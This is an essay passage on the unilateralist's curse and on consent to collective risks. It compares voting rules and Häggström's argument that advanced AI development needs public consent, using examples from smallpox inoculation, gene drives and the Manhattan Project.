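The same arithmetic applies when any one of ten governments can block a project. If the project is good and each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65 per cent. A self-sustaining gene drive could therefore be wrongly released if one country may act alone, or wrongly blocked if every country in the region has to agree.

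Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act, or to block, on their own judgement. They consider three ways of doing this:

- **Sharing evidence.** The governments could pool what they know before deciding, though some may still disagree afterwards, and sharing dangerous knowledge can itself do harm.
- **Allowing for the curse.** A government could ask how good the project would be if everyone else had judged it harmful, and act only if it still looked worthwhile.
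- **Deferring to the group.** The governments could follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they couldn't hold one.

Allowing for the curse works even when the governments can't communicate. If estimates have a standard error of 1 and true values have a standard deviation of 1 around zero, each of four governments should act only when its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. This cuts the chance that at least one goes ahead with a project worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent, but it also cuts the chance for a project worth 0.5 from 99 to 77 per cent.

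Voting can cost much more if a good idea is unpopular:

| Who can start the project | Harmful project, each actor 10% likely to approve | Good project, each 90% likely to approve | Good project, each 30% likely to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | Almost 100% | 97% |
| A majority of the ten | 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% |
| Only all ten together | Almost 0% | 35% | Almost 0% |

A majority vote works very well when most people judge well and independently. It does not protect against an error that everyone shares, and it blocks nearly every good project that only a minority can recognise as good.

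Smallpox inoculation in Boston was such a project, because a vote among the town's doctors would probably have stopped Boylston. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often been right and that conformity might have done harm in the past. They suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may already have been too hostile to independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject their principle.

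The historical record is a good defence of people like Boylston, who could try something on one patient and stop if it failed. But it does little to justify acting alone when a mistake would affect everyone and couldn't be undone, because if someone had destroyed the world that way, nobody would have survived to record it.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Limiting it to those able to carry out a project excludes anyone who decided not to develop that ability because the project seemed too dangerous. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this problem and would also leave out nearly everyone who would bear the risk.

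### Does everyone have to consent?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asks. Writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström complained that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives advanced AI might endanger.

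Häggström also describes an earlier case, in which three Manhattan Project physicists studied beforehand whether the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The project's leaders had gone ahead without asking the world's population, and being right about the physics did not give them its permission.

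In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands a procedure and is free to refuse it. Häggström accepts that this can't simply be extended to a technology that affects everyone, because hardly any large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that anything less shouldn't count as informed consent, because some people would then have no way to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom, he suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent.

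Some critics reply that people impose risks on one another all the time. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that anyone who drives to work might run somebody over, so risking other people's lives can't alone settle the matter. But drivers follow rules that voters can change, and most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it. A defender of superintelligence can say that everyone would benefit from that too, but still has to explain why the developers alone should decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

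Inaction is a harder problem, because nobody consented to it either. Some of the people who die while humanity waits would gladly have accepted a gamble that might have saved them. A surgeon can respect a patient's refusal by not operating. But if he has to operate on everybody or nobody, he can't respect both those who want the operation and those who don't. If humanity split 60 to 40 per cent in a vote on the gamble, over three billion people would be overruled, and would either run a risk they rejected or lose a chance they wanted.

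The two impositions are not quite equal, because most people can vote again ten years after a refusal, but no one can after a launch that kills everyone. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority before launching. But it won't satisfy someone who expects to die within those ten years, and a high enough threshold would let a minority block the launch permanently.

A vote would also be hard to hold fairly. Billions of people live in countries without free elections, and voters can't give informed consent to a risk that experts put anywhere from almost nothing to near certainty. A majority might accept a danger that falls mostly on other people, as rich countries could by backing geoengineering that might disrupt the monsoon. As Gardiner's reply to the desperation argument suggests, the people most at risk need protection and compensation as well as a vote.

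Consent is much easier to obtain when each person or community can decide separately whether to take the gamble. A patient can choose inoculation while her neighbour refuses, and a village can agree to a gene drive that is designed to stay local.

### People who are not yet born

Future generations can't consent to either intervention or refusal. Some of them will exist whatever we choose, and will have to live with a gene drive, a geoengineering programme or altered genes if we intervene. Others will live with malaria or warming if we refuse. The best we can do is act as their guardians and ask which choice is better for them. We are not ideal guardians, because we can take the benefits of a gamble and leave the harms for later.

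Extinction is different because later generations would never exist, which is a loss only on the impersonal view. Häggström gives the example of a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 8,000 lives if we count only people now alive, but ten billion if we also count the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom estimates could one day live on Earth.

Häggström calls future people "an impractical detour" in the argument about AI, because he believes the risk to people now alive is already well over 10 per cent and is reason enough to stop. His reasoning works for large risks but not for small ones. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a one in a million chance of dying in any given half-day. She could sensibly accept that much extra risk in return for a modest benefit, and so could everyone else alive. The whole world might therefore freely agree to a gamble that is still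 terrible if later generations count.
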